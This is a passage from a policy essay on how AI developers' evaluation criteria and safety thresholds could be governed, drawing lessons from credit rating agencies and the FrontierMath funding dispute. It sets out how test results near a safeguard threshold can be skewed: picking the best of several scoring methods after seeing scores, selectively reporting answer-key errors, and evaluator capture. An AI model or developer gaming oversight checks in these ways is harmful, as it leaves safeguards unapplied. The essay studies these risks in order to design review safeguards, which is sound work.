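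A board can stop managers who are in a hurry to launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires at least half of a rating agency's directors, and no fewer than two, to be independent of the agency, so as to make the board less dependent on management. Independent directors still need the right information. They could have objected to Moody's looser Aaa limit only if someone had told them that investors were still reading the old limit.

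Outside evaluators have their own reputations to protect, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they may avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their companies with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that there is already tension over what these evaluators may publish.

An evaluator may also be allowed to design a test but unable to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, money and model access they needed, had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and none of the projects involved a developer's safety thresholds, but a frontier developer could create the same problem by letting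 an evaluator design a new test and then giving it only two days to run it.

Public bodies can get security clearances and legal powers that private evaluators lack. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found that governments tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a few firms dominate. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical model tests and oversee private auditors for the rest. Their comparison describes how countries divide auditing between public and private bodies, though, and doesn't measure which division works best.

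A public body can also miss something important for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition systems without comparing error rates between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began comparing them only after outside researchers had published their own comparison, and it then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The best argument for public comment is that outsiders can ask questions the official testers haven't, as they did here. But commenters can assess only the information they are given, and when S&P consulted the public on its CMBS criteria in 2012, it left out its own analyst's higher estimate of losses.

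### Why the decision should come before the results

Suppose a developer has five equally defensible ways to score a test, which differ in how they treat timeouts or partly correct answers. Each gives the model's true score plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The error is zero on average if the developer picks one method in advance, but if the developer tries all five and reports the highest score, that score is the one with the largest upward error.

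The chance that all five errors are below a given value is the chance that one of them is, raised to the fifth power. From this, statisticians can calculate that the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean:

expected gain = 1.163 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points

The gain is 1.1 points with two methods to choose from and 3.1 points with ten. Real scoring methods would share some errors, since they are all applied to the same answers. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from choosing among five falls to 1.163 × 2 × √(1 − 0.75) ≈ 1.2 points.

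A small gain can matter a lot near a threshold. Suppose the developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 70% or more, and its new model's true score is 71%. With one method chosen in advance, the model has a 31% chance of scoring below 70% by luck. If the developer can pick the lowest of five independent scores, that chance rises to 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

A reviewer won't catch this by asking whether the chosen method is reasonable, because all five are. It can happen even when the developer is honest, since analysts who investigate a disappointing score but not a pleasing one are also choosing after seeing the result.

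The simplest protection is to fix the criteria before testing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluation company Forum AI locks its core questions before each round of testing and doesn't change them in response to the scores. It aims to keep 65% of its questions the same between rounds and refreshes the others. Evaluators can still follow up on surprising results, but Kalkar and colleagues want them to report the planned tests separately from any they added later.

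If the developer has already seen the results, it could report the average of the five methods' scores. This removes the bias and cuts the standard deviation from 2 points to 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.9. Alternatively, someone who hasn't seen the scores could choose the method.

Developers test models all the time, so they will nearly always know some results when they change a criterion. A workable rule is to apply a change first to the next model or risk report whose results nobody has seen. Anthropic's July 2026 edit to its threshold for automated AI research took effect a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report. Under this rule, the edit would not have applied until the following report.

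### Urgent fixes

Some fixes can't wait for the next model, such as when a grader is passing dangerous answers or a bug is producing nonsense. The developer should be able to make such a fix immediately, as long as it publishes the scores with and without the fix, and the fix expires after 30 days unless a reviewer approves it.

Until then, the developer should base safeguards on the stricter result. If the fix moves a model above the threshold, the developer adds protection at once, and if it moves the model below, the existing protection stays until the review is over. This will sometimes keep an unnecessary safeguard in place for a month, but that is worth accepting because it removes the temptation to look for bugs just before a launch as a way to avoid safeguards. Where no safeguard depends on the score, as with most benchmarks, the maintainers can mark the new score as provisional.

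S&P's analysts could have used such a route for the lower loss estimates that they applied to old mortgage securities without approval.

### Checking criteria when nothing defaults

A reviewer also has to judge whether the new criteria are better than the old ones. Rating agencies can eventually check this by counting defaults, but there is no such record for catastrophic AI risks, and no one wants the catastrophes it would take to create one.

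Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because serious reactor accidents are rare. Kalkar and colleagues point out that US licensing guidance calls for using experimental data to check the computer models that predict accidents. AI developers can likewise test parts of a dangerous task, for example by checking whether beginners with access to a model can complete a harmless laboratory procedure. But these trials are slow, and Anthropic has found that stronger models arrive before the trials end.

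Agreement with experts is quicker to check. Forum AI asked experts to judge the sources and neutrality of AI answers about the news. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. An AI judge built to imitate them scored between 0.81 and 0.97 against their consensus, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The company sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in reporting high scores. It also settled the experts' disagreements before comparing the AI judge with them, so a reviewer should ask how often the experts agreed at the start.

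Expert judgement is least reliable where AI developers need it most. Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuitions are trustworthy when the subject has regular patterns and the experts have had long practice with feedback. A doctor who diagnoses common illnesses gets that feedback, but an expert who judges whether a model could help cause a pandemic doesn't. Experts may also agree only because they share mistaken assumptions.

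Developers do have records of more ordinary failures, which they can use for something close to a back-test. Suppose a developer released 20 updates and later had to withdraw 5. It could score all 20 with both its old release test and a proposed new one.

| | Bad updates flagged | Good updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 2 of 5 | 1 of 15 |
| New test | 4 of 5 | 6 of 15 |

The new test catches twice as many bad updates, but 6 of its 10 warnings are false alarms. This may be worthwhile if a bad update harms many users. However, if the developer wrote the new test after studying the five bad updates in this comparison, it will do well on them. A fairer check is to record each test's predictions for the next ten updates and compare them with complaints and monitoring data after release.

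The developer can also test the new criteria with several graders, including AI models from other companies. If one grader puts a model above a safety threshold and another puts it below, the wording is probably too vague to use. Agreement between graders is necessary but is weak evidence that the criteria are good, since a rubric that rewards long answers could produce the same bad result with every grader.

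Reviewers could test whether graders notice what they should by borrowing a method from forensic science, where some laboratories slip test cases with known answers into routine work. An AI company could secretly train a model to have a harmless version of a forbidden skill and see whether the new criteria detect it. If none of these checks is conclusive, the reviewer should be free to report that the evidence is insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a proper finding, so that a company can't pass review by withholding information.

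### Who pays, and the FrontierMath dispute

The easiest arrangement is for the developer to hire its own reviewer. This needs no new law, but it gives the reviewer the same reason to be lenient that rating agencies have under the issuer-pays model. Developers can also affect a test by paying for it, even if they never ask for a favourable result.

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only when OpenAI announced the record score of its o3 model. A contractor then complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

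Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It admitted that many contributors hadn't known an AI company was the sponsor, though its contract had allowed it to tell them. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch was still preparing the 50 problems with hidden solutions that it would use to check this claim.

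A sponsor with this much access could also influence later corrections. Suppose 20 of the 300 official answers are wrong, and that 10 of these errors deny the sponsor's model a point it earned while the other 10 give it a point it didn't earn. If the sponsor reports only the first 10, correcting them raises its model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Every correction would be right, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but a reviewer would have to search for errors independently to rule it out.

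Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch?* that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath reduced confidence in its models' scores. Epoch promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies equal access.

An evaluator can take money from donors instead of the developer. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and $451,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both in October 2026. A grant gives an evaluator more freedom than free access to a company's models, which the company can usually withdraw. But an evaluator that gets most of its money from one donor has a reason to please that donor when the grant runs out.

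Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled levy, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. The law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would hire the evaluators, who would bid by submitting test plans. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked relevant skills, but it couldn't pick a more lenient one. The fund would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, and it wouldn't pay more for a failure than for a pass.

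The levy would be small for this industry. At 0.05%, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million a year, which is more than Epoch's large grant. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. A voluntary fund is a weaker arrangement. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* found little evidence on which funding model works best and didn't recommend one.

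### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies by law. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment that Al Franken, a Democrat, wrote with Roger Wicker, a Republican. ThinkAdvisor's *S. 3217* (2010) reports that it passed with votes from both parties, even though Christopher Dodd, the senator in charge of the wider bill, opposed it.

A proposal reproduced in an appendix to the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) would have required an issuer of a structured product to apply to a new board, most of whose members would have represented investors. The board would have chosen a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or a similar method, without considering the issuer's preference, and could have given more work to agencies whose ratings had performed well. The issuer would still have paid the fee,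 and could have bought extra ratings from any agency if it disclosed which rating came from the assigned one.

House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment and replaced the board with a two-year study, the Star Tribune reported that June. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, blames an outcry from the rating industry. One analyst suggested in Fortune's *Moody's, S&P get a study break* (2010) that the study was a way to spare lawmakers' feelings.

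The final law still favoured assignment. After its study, the SEC was to set up Franken's system or a better one, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which let it do nothing. In December 2012 its staff reported three options, which the law firm Orrick summarises as assigning agencies, strengthening the existing programme for unsolicited ratings, or finding another way to pay for ratings. The staff didn't choose one and suggested a discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013.

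At that meeting, an S&P representative warned that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. Franken described the exchange in a Senate speech printed in the *Congressional Record* (2013). He added that the programme for unsolicited ratings had produced only one or two ratings by the time of the study. The SEC never proposed an assignment rule.

Lobbying and permissive wording explain much of this outcome, but the plan also had weaknesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, SEC staff were concerned that issuers could keep shopping for extra ratings. Three agencies had about 94% of the outstanding ratings on structured products, so a lottery would at first have moved work mostly among the firms that had just failed. Dyess suggested a fund to help smaller agencies gain experience, and concluded that the board would be hard to run but better than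 letting issuers choose.

An AI version could avoid the problem of extra ratings if the law let a developer commission as many evaluations as it likes but counted only the assigned evaluator's finding in decisions about safeguards. Rewarding good evaluators would be harder than in credit rating. Franken's board could have compared ratings with defaults, but an AI board would have to judge the quality of the evaluators' work, and a careful evaluator can still be wrong.

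In 2020 an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended a milder option, letting bondholders ratify the agency an issuer had chosen. Insurers or large customers could similarly ratify an AI developer's choice of evaluator, although customers who want a new model quickly may not insist on a strict evaluator.

### Rescoring and look-backs

A developer should rescore an earlier result if people still rely on it and the change might alter it. People still rely on a result if the model is for sale, if a decision about safeguards depends on the score, or if the developer quotes the score in comparisons with newer models.

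To limit the work, the developer can first try the new criteria on a few models. If their scores move by up to 4 points, it could rescore every model within 8 points of a threshold, which leaves some margin. With a threshold of 70%, a model that scored 64% needs rescoring, while one that scored 55% can wait. Thirty days is enough if the developer only has to recalculate stored results. If it has to run new tests, the EU's six-month limit for rating agencies is a reasonable maximum.

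*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings include their assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. A similar rule for test results would give developers a reason to rescore promptly, because they couldn't use an expired result to justify weaker safeguards.

Look-backs, which check whether a conflict of interest affected an earlier decision, should cover more for AI than the job moves that trigger the SEC's version. Any of these discoveries should start one:

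- Someone who worked on the change at an outside evaluator took a job with the developer within a year.
- A reviewer, or a close relative, owned shares in the developer.
- The evaluator had not disclosed funding from the developer, or the developer's access to the test.
- Sales targets or launch dates influenced the change.

The last item would cover managers like those at S&P who set commercial goals for a new model. Someone uninvolved would then read the old and new criteria, without seeing any scores, and decide whether the change was justified. The affected results would carry a public warning until that person had finished. FrontierMath would have qualified for a look-back because of the undisclosed funding, and testing o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see would have been a sensible way to do it.

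### Matching the review to the stakes

Nobody could review every change this thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. Stein and colleagues think a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Leading developers release models about every two months, so a month of public comment would take up about half the time between releases.

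| Change | Who approves it | When it takes effect | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix that can't affect results | Any colleague | At once | Leave them |
| New tasks or grader for a public benchmark | Someone who didn't propose it; public comment for a major revision | Before the next models' scores are known | Rescore the leading models |
| New rubric, grader or reward weights for a widely used model | An internal team that can stop the release | Before training, with a second check before release | Score the old and new models with the old criteria |
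| Stricter safety threshold | The safety team, with the board confirming later | At once | Rescore models near the threshold |
| Looser safety threshold, or an easier test for one | The board, after a report from an assigned outside evaluator | After a month's public notice, starting with the next model | Rescore every model in use |

Developers will object most to the last row, because it could delay a launch over a threshold that really was too strict. But developers rarely need to loosen a threshold urgently, and a developer that expects this problem can start the review before it has a model ready to launch.

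An assigned evaluator would also need access to the developer's test results and models. Otherwise it would see only a summary, as a board does. For tests that involve dangerous biological knowledge, the evaluator would probably need to be a public body whose staff have security clearance.

Capture is harder to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators and AI company staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A reviewer with no financial conflict may therefore still find the company's reasoning more natural than an outsider would. Other evaluators may lean towards alarming findings because they went into the field to warn people. Rotating reviewers helps with both problems only if the pool includes people with different views. A public body that assigns reviewers could also come under political pressure, though it would have less to gain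 from choosing a reviewer than from setting the threshold itself.

Most of the institutions this system needs don't exist yet. In the meantime, a developer that wants to loosen a threshold could publish a list of qualified evaluators, let someone outside the company choose one at random, and promise in advance to publish that evaluator's conclusion.
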